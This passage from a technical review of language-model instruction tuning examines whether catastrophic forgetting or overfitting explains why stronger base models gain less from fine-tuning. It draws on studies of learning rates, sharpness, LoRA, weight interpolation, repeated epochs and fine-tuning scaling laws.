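In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters on Anthropic-HH at a range of learning rates, and tracked the training loss and scores on six tests of general ability. Tuning always lowered the test scores. Among models that had reached the same training loss, scores fell more for those tuned at a higher learning rate.

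Comparing models with the same training loss helps separate forgetting from overfitting. These models fit the examples equally well on average, so how closely they fit can't explain why one has forgotten more than another.

Rofin and colleagues traced the difference to the size of each step. As they lengthened a step, each increase reduced the loss by less than the one before, but the model's internal representations kept rotating away from the base model's in proportion to the step's length. Larger steps therefore change the representations more for each unit of loss they remove.

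The base model's sharpness also matters. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss, which measures how strongly the loss curves upward in its most curved direction. When sharpness is high, a small change to the weights in that direction raises the loss a lot.

The learning rate limits how sharp a region training can settle in. In a valley where the loss is ½λ*x*², λ is the sharpness, and a step of gradient descent at learning rate η moves the model from *x* to (1 − ηλ)*x*. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last, and the model leaves the valley. Lowering η towards the end of pretraining raises this limit, so the model can settle somewhere sharper. Rofin and colleagues caution that nobody has proved that language models follow this rule exactly, since developers train them with more complicated methods.

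Their measurements fit it, however. Computing the true sharpness of a large model takes too much compute, so they measured how much its predictions changed when they added noise to its weights. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, sharpness stayed steady while the pretraining learning rate was constant, then jumped when the rate came down. When they fine-tuned checkpoints from before and after the drop in learning rate, forgetting jumped at the same point.

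Rofin and colleagues conclude that the falling learning rate, rather than the number of tokens alone, drives overtraining. This could explain part of the OLMo-1B result, but not the results from the smaller models that Springer and colleagues trained. Every one of those runs ended at a learning rate of zero, and sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens. Most of the evidence from Rofin and colleagues also comes from models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, and they describe the link between the falling rate and sharpness as correlational.

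### Flatter base models

If sharpness causes forgetting, then a flatter base model of the same strength should forget less. Watts and colleagues tested this with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that lowers the loss at the worst nearby setting of the weights as well as at the current one:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert \le \rho} L(\theta + \epsilon)$$

where ρ sets how far away "nearby" reaches. They pretrained models of 20 to 150 million parameters with SAM and with AdamW, the usual method. In the 60-million-parameter models with the longest pretraining, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 after AdamW and by 0.1 after SAM, for the same success at learning the code.

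SAM still helped when the two base models had the same pretraining loss. Two models can therefore be equally strong before fine-tuning and lose very different amounts of what they know during it, depending on how they were trained. SAM helped least on Tülu 3, the general instruction dataset, perhaps because its text is closest to the pretraining data.

Watts and colleagues ran a larger test with OLMo-2-1B, which had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens. They trained it on 50 billion more, once with SAM and once with the standard recipe. Before fine-tuning, the SAM version scored slightly lower on a set of benchmarks, at 42.9 against 43.2. When both versions were fine-tuned on Tülu 3, the SAM version lost 35% less performance than the standard one. It lost 31% less when the fine-tuning data was one mathematics dataset and 22% less with another, but did no better with a dataset about music.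 For general instruction data, about a third of the performance loss was therefore due to a property of the base model other than its strength.

### Avoidable forgetting

Much forgetting may come from the choice of training settings. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to use software tools. The settings that gave the best score on the new task also badly damaged the model's other abilities. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches (fewer examples per update), the model scored 1.0 point lower on the new task but 9.3 points higher on the others.

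They found the same when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU questions. One choice of training settings improved MMLU more than the settings in an earlier report of severe forgetting, and did essentially no harm on other tasks. These were narrow tasks with clear right answers, so changing the settings may not prevent forgetting as easily in general instruction tuning.

This result matters for the OLMo-1B experiments because Springer and colleagues chose each learning rate only by its score on the tuning task. A lower rate might have avoided some of the losses on ARC and the other benchmarks while scoring nearly as well on the tuning task. The drop on AlpacaEval is harder to attribute to the choice of learning rate, since they had already picked the rates that did best on instruction following.

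### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

In an earlier study, *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA. They tuned Llama 2 and other models both ways on datasets of 1,000 to 326,000 examples and compared each tuned model's token choices with its base model's, much as Lin and colleagues had.

LoRA changed the model's choice of tokens mainly in the first 5% of each sentence, while full fine-tuning changed it throughout. GPT-4 nonetheless rated models tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples as more factual and more helpful than models fully tuned on 326 times as many. Ghosh and colleagues concluded that full fine-tuning degrades a model's knowledge and that LoRA mostly teaches a model how to begin a response.

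They also found that when a fully tuned model's output differed from its base model's, about 81% of the words it used appeared in the instruction data. They took this as a sign that the model was borrowing from its training examples, but this is weak evidence because a dataset of 52,000 responses contains most ordinary words.

These experiments can't separate forgetting from overfitting. Ghosh and colleagues trained every model for three epochs, and they suggest overfitting as a cause. They also used a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵, two and a half times the rate Wang and colleagues used for their smaller Tülu models. According to later findings by Rofin and colleagues, the higher rate would have made full fine-tuning forget more. Tuning shifted the larger models' token choices less, which doesn't support the idea that strong models suffer most.

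### Moving part of the way back to the base model

If tuning does some good and some harm, undoing part of it might remove more harm than good. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, tried this on 18 released models without any training. They mixed the weights of each base model, *W*_B, with those of its instruct version, *W*_I:

$$W_\lambda = W_B + \lambda\,(W_I - W_B)$$

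Setting λ = 0 gives the base model, and λ = 1 gives the instruct model. The experiment covered nine evenly spaced values of λ on 21 language tasks, with worked examples in the prompt.

The best score always came at a λ below 1, often slightly above one half. In 17 of the 18 models, the best mixture beat both the base and the instruct version, as expected if tuning brings both gains and losses. The table compares model sizes within each family, and its last two columns show how far the instruct model scored below the best mixture.

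| Family | Sizes | Base to instruct, smaller | Base to instruct, larger | Shortfall, smaller | Shortfall, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7B, 70B | −1.4 | −3.9 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3 | 8B, 70B | −1.1 | −1.9 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B | +1.9 | +0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B, 3B | +2.2 | +2.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Mixtral | 8x7B, 8x22B | −0.8 | −2.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| OLMo 2 | 7B, 13B | −0.3 | +0.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 |

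In every family but OLMo 2, the larger model gained less or lost more from tuning and had more to recover, although several of the differences are tiny. This is the best support for the idea that tuning harms larger models more. But the instruct versions had gone through the developers' full post-training, and İrsoy and colleagues note that such models tend to give long, chatty answers where these tasks call for short, exact ones, so some of the shortfall may be due to style.

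The mixtures that scored best on these tasks were worse at following instructions. For Llama 2 70B, the best mixture's win rate on AlpacaEval was 16.6 points below the instruct model's. A mixture closer to the instruct model, with λ = 0.625, kept nearly all of the win rate, and its task average was still 5.9% higher than the instruct model's.

Mixing a fine-tuned model with the model it was trained from does not always work. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, tried this with specialised models. It helped slightly for one reasoning model, whose training had moved its weights by only 1.8% of their original size. For another, whose weights had moved by about 20%, the mixture often repeated words without ever reaching an answer. The mixture also did badly for a coding model whose weights had moved by 87%. General instruction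 tuning may usually move the weights little enough for the method to work.

### Forgetting by model size

Harmon and colleagues also measured forgetting more directly, by checking each question before and after post-training. A benchmark average can stay the same while a model loses hundreds of answers and gains hundreds of others. They counted the answers that went from right to wrong and those that went from wrong to right, then subtracted the number expected from guessing. With *k* options, a score of *a* before and *b* after (as fractions), guessing alone moves a share of

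$$\frac{(1-a)(1-b)}{k-1}$$

of the questions in each direction. For a model that scores 70% both times on four-option questions, that is 3%.

The table gives their totals, as percentages of all questions, for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and the coding versions in the same family. "Known before" also excludes lucky guesses.

| Model | Known before | Lost | Gained | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.2 | 8.5 | 10.5 | +2.0 |
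| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.6 | 8.2 | 11.0 | +2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7 | 8.0 | 8.9 | +0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.3 | 6.7 | 8.2 | +1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 48.2 | 13.0 | 7.4 | −5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 57.6 | 10.9 | 9.3 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 66.2 | 8.9 | 8.6 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 72.2 | 8.4 | 7.6 | −0.8 |

The larger models knew more before tuning and lost a smaller share of that knowledge. Qwen2.5 3B lost about 17% and Qwen2.5 32B about 9%. In the general models, the net change was somewhat smaller at 14B and 32B, but only because tuning corrected fewer answers at those sizes. This is consistent with strong models having little left to learn, and is the opposite of what the forgetting view predicts.

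On two groups of questions, however, larger models tended to have greater losses. On a group that mixes factual questions with tasks such as counting objects, losses rose from 6.8% at 3B to 23.4% at 14B, then fell to 15.3% at 32B. On two tasks about sport and films, they rose from 11.7% to 15.2%. A stronger model could therefore be forgetting more facts even though its overall losses are smaller.

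One limit of these counts is that they again come from released instruct models. Another is that Harmon and colleagues gave the base models worked examples but let the instruct models reason step by step without any, so some lost answers may reflect the change of prompt. They warn that a model may still know an answer that it doesn't produce when asked in the new way.

Other studies of model size have found otherwise. Harmon and colleagues cite an earlier study in which forgetting increased with size among models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that larger models start with better general abilities, but that models of every size face the same trade-off between improving on a new task and keeping old abilities.

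Whether fine-tuning overwrites what coding models already know depends on the model family and the test. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* includes two tests of filling gaps in existing code, a skill these models learn in pretraining. In SAFIM, the model mostly fills in whole blocks or conditions, while in ClassEval-Infilling it fills in a single missing line. The table shows the change in score, in points, from the base model to the instruct model.

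| Model | SAFIM | ClassEval-Infilling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | +0.6 | −7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | −1.6 | −5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | −7.6 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | −12.3 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | −20.7 | −2.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | −36.8 | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | −53.2 | −0.4 |

On SAFIM, larger models lost more in both families, and DeepSeek-Coder lost far more than Qwen2.5-Coder. On single-line infilling, the losses mostly shrank with size. After tuning, the largest DeepSeek model scored only 11.0 on SAFIM but still filled in 79.5% of the single lines, so it had kept most of its ability to fill gaps. The low SAFIM score more likely came from writing extra code around the answer, a habit the researchers noticed in instruct models.

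The same researchers also tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on two public instruction datasets and tested it at 12 points during training. Instruction following improved while gap-filling generally declined. This decline came from supervised fine-tuning alone, since there was no later stage of post-training.

### Longer pretraining against larger size

Longer pretraining and larger size both make a base model stronger, but they may have opposite effects on forgetting. Three groups of researchers found that longer pretraining at a fixed size made models more sensitive to changes in their weights. Larger models often forgot less, and OLMo-7B did not show a harmful effect that appeared in OLMo-1B after pretraining on the same amount of text. One possible reason is that the larger model had seen fewer tokens per parameter, but no experiment here varied size and pretraining length separately in models big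 enough to be useful assistants.

This makes it hard to attribute the shrinking gain in the Tülu models to forgetting. LLaMA 65B had seen about 22 tokens per parameter and LLaMA 7B about 143, both far below the 2,500 at which OLMo-1B's results began to worsen. If the ratio matters, the 7B model should have been more fragile, but it gained much more. Wang and colleagues also halved the learning rate for the 65B model, which should have protected it further, yet it still lost points on some tests. It may have lost more because it had more to lose, but probably not because it was more sensitive to tuning.

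Forgetting is a better explanation for small models with very long pretraining. Among these models, a stronger base model can end up worse after tuning than a weaker one, even when the instruction data is neither small nor repeated.

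## Whether memorising a small dataset lowers performance, and in which models

For overfitting to explain why stronger models gain less from general instruction tuning, memorising a small dataset must lower a model's performance, and must do so sooner in stronger models. Neither is reliably true. Models often keep improving at the kind of task in their training data long after their validation loss starts to rise, although their other abilities tend to get worse. Comparisons between models give conflicting results, and in the two most recent ones the smaller model overfitted more.

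### Sixteen passes over InstructGPT's training data

InstructGPT's ratings kept improving long after its validation loss began to worsen, so Ouyang and colleagues chose their final models using a reward model, which predicts the responses people will prefer. The reward model's scores predicted people's ratings better than validation loss did.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" used 16 epochs for all three sizes of GPT-3, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, after a search for the best number. If the largest model had done much better with fewer epochs, the search should have favoured a shorter run, but the paper doesn't report whether each size was searched separately. Two other settings may have limited the harm from memorisation. The largest model had about half the learning rate of the others, and training used dropout, which switches off random parts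 of the network and makes exact examples harder to memorise. The ratings covered only requests like those in the training data, so they don't show whether the models got worse at anything else.

Repetition did hurt the reward model that Ouyang and colleagues trained on pairs of responses, with each response appearing in up to eight pairs. The model overfitted within one epoch when they shuffled all the pairs together. Processing all the pairs for a request in one update made it much better at predicting people's choices in new pairs. Repeated examples can therefore lower accuracy as well as worsen the loss, at least when a model learns to choose between two responses rather than write one.

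### How accuracy can improve while validation loss worsens

Validation loss depends on the probability that a model gives to one particular text. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test depends on whether the right option gets a higher probability than the others. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, measured both as they pretrained an ordinary language model with a billion parameters on 64 passes over 1.5 billion tokens. Write ℓ_right for the model's loss on the right option and ℓ_wrong for its loss on a wrong one. The gap between them determines how strongly the model prefers the right option:

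$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{wrong}} - \ell_{\text{right}}, \qquad \frac{p_{\text{right}}}{p_{\text{wrong}}} = e^{\Delta}$$

Once the model began to overfit, its loss rose on both the right and wrong options, but faster on the wrong ones. Suppose the loss on the right option goes from 2.0 to 3.0 and the loss on the wrong one from 2.5 to 4.0. The probability of the right option falls from 14% to 5%, but that option goes from being 1.6 times as likely as the wrong one to 2.7 times as likely.

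Ni and colleagues averaged the loss over all the wrong options, but a model gets a question wrong if any one of them has a lower loss than the right option. A wider gap between that average and the loss on the right option therefore doesn't guarantee a higher score, though scores in their experiments often kept rising.

They suggest that repetition makes a model overconfident about some stretches of text. Suppose two opening words are equally good, and each begins half of the held-out responses. A model that gives each word a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.69 on that token. If it memorises examples that all use the first word, and then gives that word 99% and the other 1%, its average loss rises to 2.31. Its responses may be just as good, because either word was acceptable. Ni and colleagues similarly hypothesise that overconfidence about unimportant tokens does little harm to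 written answers.

Tirumala and colleagues observed a related split between loss and accuracy when they trained a model once on a batch of new text and then returned to the original training data. The model's accuracy at predicting the new text's tokens fell at first and then levelled off, while its loss on the same text kept rising.

A rising validation loss can still be an early warning. Ni and colleagues found that performance fell with enough repetition, but usually long after the loss began to rise.

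### Repeated long reasoning examples

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that memorisation coincided with better performance. The researchers fine-tuned three base models, Olmo3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, on long step-by-step reasoning generated by other models, covering mathematics, coding, instruction following and general conversation. Every run had 51,200 updates, with one example per update, so runs with more passes over the data used fewer distinct examples. They chose each model's learning rate by how well it worked in the single-pass run, which should have favoured that run if anything.

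The table shows the models' average scores on GPQA and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. The number in parentheses is the share of response tokens in the training data for which the model's top prediction was correct.

| Passes × examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 17.2 (75.7%) | 15.0 (76.6%) | 8.4 (76.6%) |
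| 2 × 25,600 | 22.6 (78.8%) | 18.9 (79.4%) | 16.2 (81.5%) |
| 4 × 12,800 | 27.6 (84.1%) | 25.4 (84.2%) | 21.8 (88.5%) |
| 8 × 6,400 | 36.5 (92.2%) | 33.4 (91.6%) | 29.1 (96.1%) |
| 16 × 3,200 | 38.5 (98.0%) | 37.6 (97.7%) | 25.7 (99.9%) |
| 32 × 1,600 | 38.8 (100%) | 36.2 (100%) | 22.9 (100%) |
| 64 × 800 | 38.9 (100%) | 34.4 (100%) | 18.7 (100%) |
| 128 × 400 | 38.4 (100%) | 30.4 (100%) | 12.4 (100%) |

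Olmo3-7B scored more than twice as high after 16 passes over 3,200 examples as after one pass over 51,200, even though it was overfitting by the usual definition. Its validation loss rose substantially as the passes increased, and after 16 passes it predicted 98% of the training tokens correctly, compared with 76% after a single pass. Most of the correct predictions after a single pass probably came from general skill with language.

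Each row of the table changes both the number of passes and the number of examples, so the table can't isolate the effect of extra passes over the same data. In a second experiment, which comes closer to isolating it, the researchers trained Olmo3-7B on mathematics solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They quadrupled the number of passes over each of four datasets, and the score rose every time. With 1,600 examples, going from 4 to 16 passes raised it from 22.1 to 35.5, and with 800 examples, going from 8 to 32 passes raised it from 25.4 to 30.1. The score also rose all four times when the solutions came from a much weaker Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters.

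Olmo3-7B scored higher after 16 passes of training on solutions with incorrect final answers than after training on correct solutions, with 40.0 versus 37.3 on AIME 2024 and 29.3 versus 23.4 on GPQA. The researchers suggest that the incorrect solutions came from harder problems, which may have made them more useful. The result also suggests that the model was learning how to write out a long argument more than particular facts or methods. The researchers also suggest that repetition may draw out abilities the base model already has, as we would expect if strong models have little left to learn.

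### Learning to finish an answer

Much of the improvement came from the models learning to finish their answers within the 30,000-token limit, because the researchers counted unfinished answers as wrong. Olmo3-7B's results on GPQA were as follows.

| Passes × examples | Answers finished | Finished answers that were correct | All answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 30.8% | 43.0% | 13.3% |
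| 4 × 12,800 | 61.6% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| 16 × 3,200 | 98.6% | 40.6% | 40.0% |

(These overall scores are a few points higher than the GPQA scores that the paper reports elsewhere for the same settings.)

Accuracy among finished answers hardly changed, so the overall score tripled mainly because the model finished three times as many answers. Its reasoning may also have improved a little. After one pass, the model probably finished mostly the easier questions, but after 16 passes it finished nearly all the questions and was right almost as often.

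More practice at ending a response can't be the whole reason. Every update used one complete example, so each run included the end of a response 51,200 times. The model learned to stop more effectively from repeated endings than from the same number of different ones, and the researchers leave the reason as an open problem.

This makes the result hard to apply to ordinary instruction data. A model that answers a request in 60 tokens has much less trouble finishing, so repetition may help it much less. But the experiment shows that a model can memorise nearly all of a small dataset and still do better on new problems.

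### The smaller Qwen model's earlier decline

The smaller of the two Qwen models lost more of its peak score with repeated training, the opposite of what the overfitting account predicts. Qwen3-4B peaked at 29.1 after 8 passes and fell 57%, to 12.4, after 128. Qwen3-8B peaked at 37.6 after 16 passes and fell 19%, to 30.4, after 128. Both models still scored higher after 128 passes over 400 examples than after one pass over 51,200.

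Qwen3-4B also memorised its training data faster. By 8 passes it predicted 96.1% of the tokens correctly, compared with 91.6% for Qwen3-8B. Its higher learning rate (3×10⁻⁵, compared with 2×10⁻⁵ for the other two models) may be part of the reason, because larger steps can speed up memorisation and harm performance more. The falling number of examples may also explain some of the decline after the peak.

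Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B are a fairer comparison, because they had the same learning rate and memorised their data at almost the same speed. Qwen3-8B lost 7 points after its peak, while Olmo3-7B lost half a point. The degree of memorisation therefore doesn't determine how much a model's performance falls.

The researchers also tested whether Olmo3-7B had lost general knowledge. They compared repeated passes over 200 examples with single passes over larger datasets, using the same number of updates. Both kinds of training lowered its MMLU score, but the repeated passes lowered it less. If memorising a few examples were especially damaging to other abilities, repetition should have lowered the score more.

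### Repeated training on customers' tasks

O'Neill and colleagues at the AI company Baseten found a clearer decline in other abilities. They fine-tuned models on four customers' tasks, in security, leasing, support and documentation, using 5,000 examples per task. For each task, they trained separate models for one, two, four and eight epochs. Most runs used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with both full fine-tuning and LoRA, and a smaller set used Qwen3-1.7B.

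For the 8B models, validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs in every case. By eight epochs it had risen by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B overfitted more, which is again the opposite of what the overfitting explanation predicts.

Scores on the trained task held steady or rose through eight epochs. A separate language model graded the responses by each customer's criteria. But O'Neill and colleagues had built the training data by revising responses until they met the same criteria, so a high score shows that the model learned the intended task but doesn't independently measure quality.

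Validation loss predicted grades better when the researchers compared single-epoch runs with different learning rates and batch sizes. For a given model, task and tuning method, runs with lower loss generally received higher grades. Loss was less reliable for comparing model families. Before fine-tuning, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some tasks but received lower grades. Loss and grades also diverged when the researchers increased the number of epochs, much as loss and ratings had for InstructGPT.

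Other abilities declined even while the task scores held. IFEval tests whether a model obeys precise instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. In about half the cases, IFEval scores fell with more epochs. In the worst case described, full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on support data, the score fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. LoRA gave no clear protection. After the longest runs, training on one customer's task also lowered the average score on each of the other three tasks by 0.05 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1.

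These results probably come from models that had already been through their developers' post-training. O'Neill and colleagues call their starting models base models, but the untuned 8B model already scored 0.78 on IFEval, and the largest models elsewhere in the study have "Instruct" in their names. Instruction data in pretraining might explain part of that score, but earlier post-training is the more likely explanation. If so, the falling IFEval scores show assistants losing a skill they already had rather than base models failing to acquire it.

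Memorisation also doesn't explain the whole drop in performance. O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the support data for eight epochs, once with a learning rate that fell during training and once with a constant one. Validation loss was almost the same, at 0.14 and 0.13, but the IFEval score was 0.39 with the falling rate and 0.15 with the constant one. Both runs repeated the data equally often, so the difference came from the learning rate. This was a single pair of runs, but it fits the evidence that larger steps cause more forgetting.

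### Abilities outside the training subject

Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, also found that the best number of epochs depends on what the test measures. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of general text, followed by 50 billion tokens that were mostly mathematics. They then fine-tuned it for between 1 and 32 epochs on 100,000 mathematics problems with solutions.

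Qi and colleagues found that scores on new mathematics problems rose until about eight epochs and then levelled off, with no decline by 32 epochs. Scores on four other kinds of reasoning, involving code, logic, tables and common sense, peaked at two to four epochs and then fell, so testing only mathematics would not have revealed the harm.

They then trained for a single epoch and varied the dataset size from 50,000 to 400,000 examples. Mathematics scores kept rising, but scores on the other tasks fluctuated and sometimes fell. The model saw no example twice, so repetition can't have caused those declines. Training on a single subject seems to weaken other skills, which looks more like forgetting than overfitting.

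Ruan and colleagues also found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored lower on less familiar tests when trained for more epochs. Qi and colleagues varied the number of epochs for only one base model, so their results don't show whether a stronger one would have performed best after fewer epochs.

### Larger models and the onset of overfitting

Among models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, Tirumala and colleagues found that the larger ones had generally memorised more of their training text before validation loss began to rise. Larger models also memorise faster, however, so they could still reach that point in fewer epochs. The study counted every correctly predicted token as memorised, including tokens that a larger model could have predicted without seeing the text. The result still shows that a large model can fit more of its training data before its validation loss rises.

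Results from pretraining on very little text give the overfitting explanation more support. Ni and colleagues trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from scratch for 96 passes over a billion tokens. Among the ordinary language models, the larger ones did worse on both the benchmarks and validation loss. But these models learned only from that small dataset, whereas a base model gets its abilities from hundreds or thousands of times as much text before fine-tuning. Instruction tuning also rarely involves 96 passes.

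The strongest evidence from fine-tuning is still the LLaMA experiment by Yuan and colleagues. Training for 24 epochs on a small set of school mathematics problems lowered the performance of the stronger models far more than that of the weaker ones, even on the trained task.

One possible reason is that the LLaMA experiment used the same peak learning rate for every model size. O'Neill and colleagues found that the best learning rate for LoRA barely changed with size, but that larger models were the first to become unstable when the rate was too high. Ouyang and colleagues searched for a suitable rate and settled on a lower one for their largest model. A rate that was safe for LLaMA 7B over 24 epochs may have been too high for the 70B model. Nobody appears to have repeated the LLaMA experiment with a separately chosen rate for each size, so this explanation is untested.

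### The trained task and other abilities

Memorisation alone poorly predicts harm on the trained task. InstructGPT's ratings, Olmo3-7B's reasoning scores and the customers' task scores all held steady or improved as validation loss rose. The declines in the LLaMA models and Qwen3-4B show that enough repetition can lower performance, but the number of passes before this happens varies greatly with the model, the data and the learning rate.

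Other abilities are more vulnerable and often begin to decline after two to four epochs of training on a narrow task. But these declines also occur without repeated examples, and their size depends heavily on the learning rate, so overfitting is at most part of the cause. Training on general instruction data may cause smaller declines than training on one task.

The evidence that memorisation lowers performance sooner in stronger models is even weaker. Repetition hurt larger models more in the LLaMA experiments and in pretraining on very little text, but it hurt the smaller model more in both recent fine-tuning comparisons. No one has yet tested this directly on general instruction data.

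Overfitting is especially unlikely to explain the shrinking gains in the Tülu models, which were trained for only two epochs. None of these fine-tuning experiments found repetition starting to do harm much earlier than that, even with much smaller datasets.

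## Whether more instruction data restores the gain

More instruction data usually improves strong models, but there is little evidence that it would raise their gains to the level of weaker models' gains. In two experiments that varied both model size and dataset size, extra examples reduced the loss by about the same proportion at every model size. In a third experiment, which measured accuracy, larger models benefited more, though the training settings may have exaggerated the difference.

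Suppose 5,000 examples raise a weaker model's score by 12 points and a stronger model's by 4. If the small dataset is limiting the stronger model's gain, tripling it might raise the gains to 13 points for the weaker model and 10 for the stronger. If the stronger model has little left to learn, the gains might become 14 and 5. The added examples have to be new, not repeats of the old ones.

### Three model sizes and three dataset sizes

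O'Neill and colleagues ran this kind of test on Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They trained each model with LoRA for one epoch on 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 examples of a customer's task, using the same learning rate and batch size. Tripling the number of examples cut validation loss by about 20% on the leasing task and 8% on the security task, and the reductions were nearly the same for all three models.

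The larger models started from a lower loss, so the same percentage reduction was a smaller absolute improvement. For example, a 20% cut lowers a small model's loss from 0.50 to 0.40, a drop of 0.10, but lowers a large model's loss from 0.40 to 0.32, a drop of 0.08. Extra data did not help the larger models more in either percentage or absolute terms.

However, the experiment is weak evidence about overfitting. No run repeated an example, so even the models with the smallest dataset had little chance to memorise it. The runs with more data also had three times as many updates, so some of the improvement may come from longer training. The largest model was only three and a half times the size of the smallest, whereas LLaMA 65B is about nine times the size of LLaMA 7B.

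A lower loss also doesn't guarantee better work. In a separate experiment by O'Neill and colleagues, eight passes over 5,000 examples raised the graded score by 0.32 to 0.66, on a scale from 0 to 1, for three of their four tasks. On the fourth, leasing, the untuned models already did well and the score barely rose. Yet leasing was the task where extra data cut the loss most. Both tasks tested with extra data are also narrow business tasks, and general instruction data might behave differently.

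### A scaling law for fine-tuning

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, covered a wider range. They pretrained models with 1 to 16 billion parameters at Google, then fine-tuned them on translation and summarisation with up to 25 million examples. They found that one formula fitted the results well:

$$L(X, D) = \frac{A}{X^{\alpha} D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here *L* is the loss on test examples, measured as perplexity, and *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples. *X* is either the number of parameters or the amount of pretraining data, with a separate fit for each. *E* is the part of the loss that neither a better base model nor more examples can reduce, and *A*, α and β are constants that depend on the task.

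Because the formula multiplies the two effects, doubling the examples shrinks the part of the loss above the floor by the same proportion for every base model. The absolute improvement is

$$L(X, D) - L(X, 2D) = \left(1 - 2^{-\beta}\right)\frac{A}{X^{\alpha} D^{\beta}}$$

which gets smaller as *X* grows. A weaker model therefore gains more from each doubling, and its lead in total gain widens. If this law held for general instruction tuning, more data would never close the gap, at least as measured by loss.

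Zhang and colleagues also tried a formula that adds the effects of model size and data, so that doubling the data lowers the loss by the same absolute amount at every model size. For full fine-tuning across model sizes, the formula that multiplies the effects predicted held-out results better on all three datasets. Neither formula allows extra data to help larger models more, but if it helped them much more, both formulas should have predicted badly. Zhang and colleagues also scored each run at the checkpoint with the best validation loss, which should have removed most of the harm from training too long.

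The exponents can be used to estimate roughly how much more data would have the same effect as a better base model. Doubling *X* has the same effect as multiplying the number of examples by 2^(α/β). The table applies this to full fine-tuning.

| Task | α for model size | α for pretraining data | β | Examples needed to match a model twice the size | Examples needed to match twice the pretraining |
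|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 11 times as many | 2.6 times as many |
| English–Chinese translation | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 5.4 times as many | 2.3 times as many |
| Summarisation | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.087 | 6.8 times as many | 2.4 times as many |

A developer with 500,000 pairs of English and German sentences would need about 5.5 million to match the effect of doubling the model's size. This favours spending on a larger base model when examples are scarce or expensive. But the formula leaves out costs, and a model twice the size costs more to run each time. Where another model can generate good examples cheaply, more data may still be the better choice. Doubling the pretraining data helps much less than doubling the model's size, but Zhang and colleagues measured this with unfinished checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, which they acknowledge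 is not ideal.

The law is less informative about small datasets. The smallest dataset for full fine-tuning had 100,000 examples, more than most of the datasets in the debate about overfitting. The LoRA runs started at 8,000 examples, and in those runs each doubling of the data removed only 2% to 5% of the loss above the floor.

### Larger returns for larger models

The best evidence that more data helps strong models more comes from Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. To test the hypothesis behind LIMA, they fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models for three epochs on datasets of increasing size, and fitted

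$$P = a D^{1/b}$$

where *P* is the score as a percentage and *D* is the number of examples. A larger *b* means that the score rises by a smaller proportion with each doubling. The next table uses their fitted values to calculate how many points the extra examples added.

| Task | Increase in examples | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1,000 to 7,500 | +15.0 | +17.1 | +6.0 | +20.6 |
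| Questions needing several facts | 1,000 to 2,700 | +4.5 | +6.8 | +2.0 | +5.2 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 1,000 to 5,000 | +7.0 | +9.9 | +6.4 | +12.3 |

The larger model gained more in every comparison, even though it had fewer errors left to remove. On the mathematics problems, the extra data removed about 28% of the remaining errors for Llama 3 8B and 55% for Llama 3 70B. We would expect this if small datasets were limiting strong models' gains.

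But there are reasons to doubt the size of the difference. Raghavendra and colleagues ran few experiments at 70B because of the cost, and they used larger batches at that size. With 100 examples, the 8B model had about 150 updates and the 70B model about 19. If that was too few for the 70B model to learn the task, its scores after training on small datasets would be too low, and the benefit of more data would look too large. They note that batch size had a big effect on results with small datasets.

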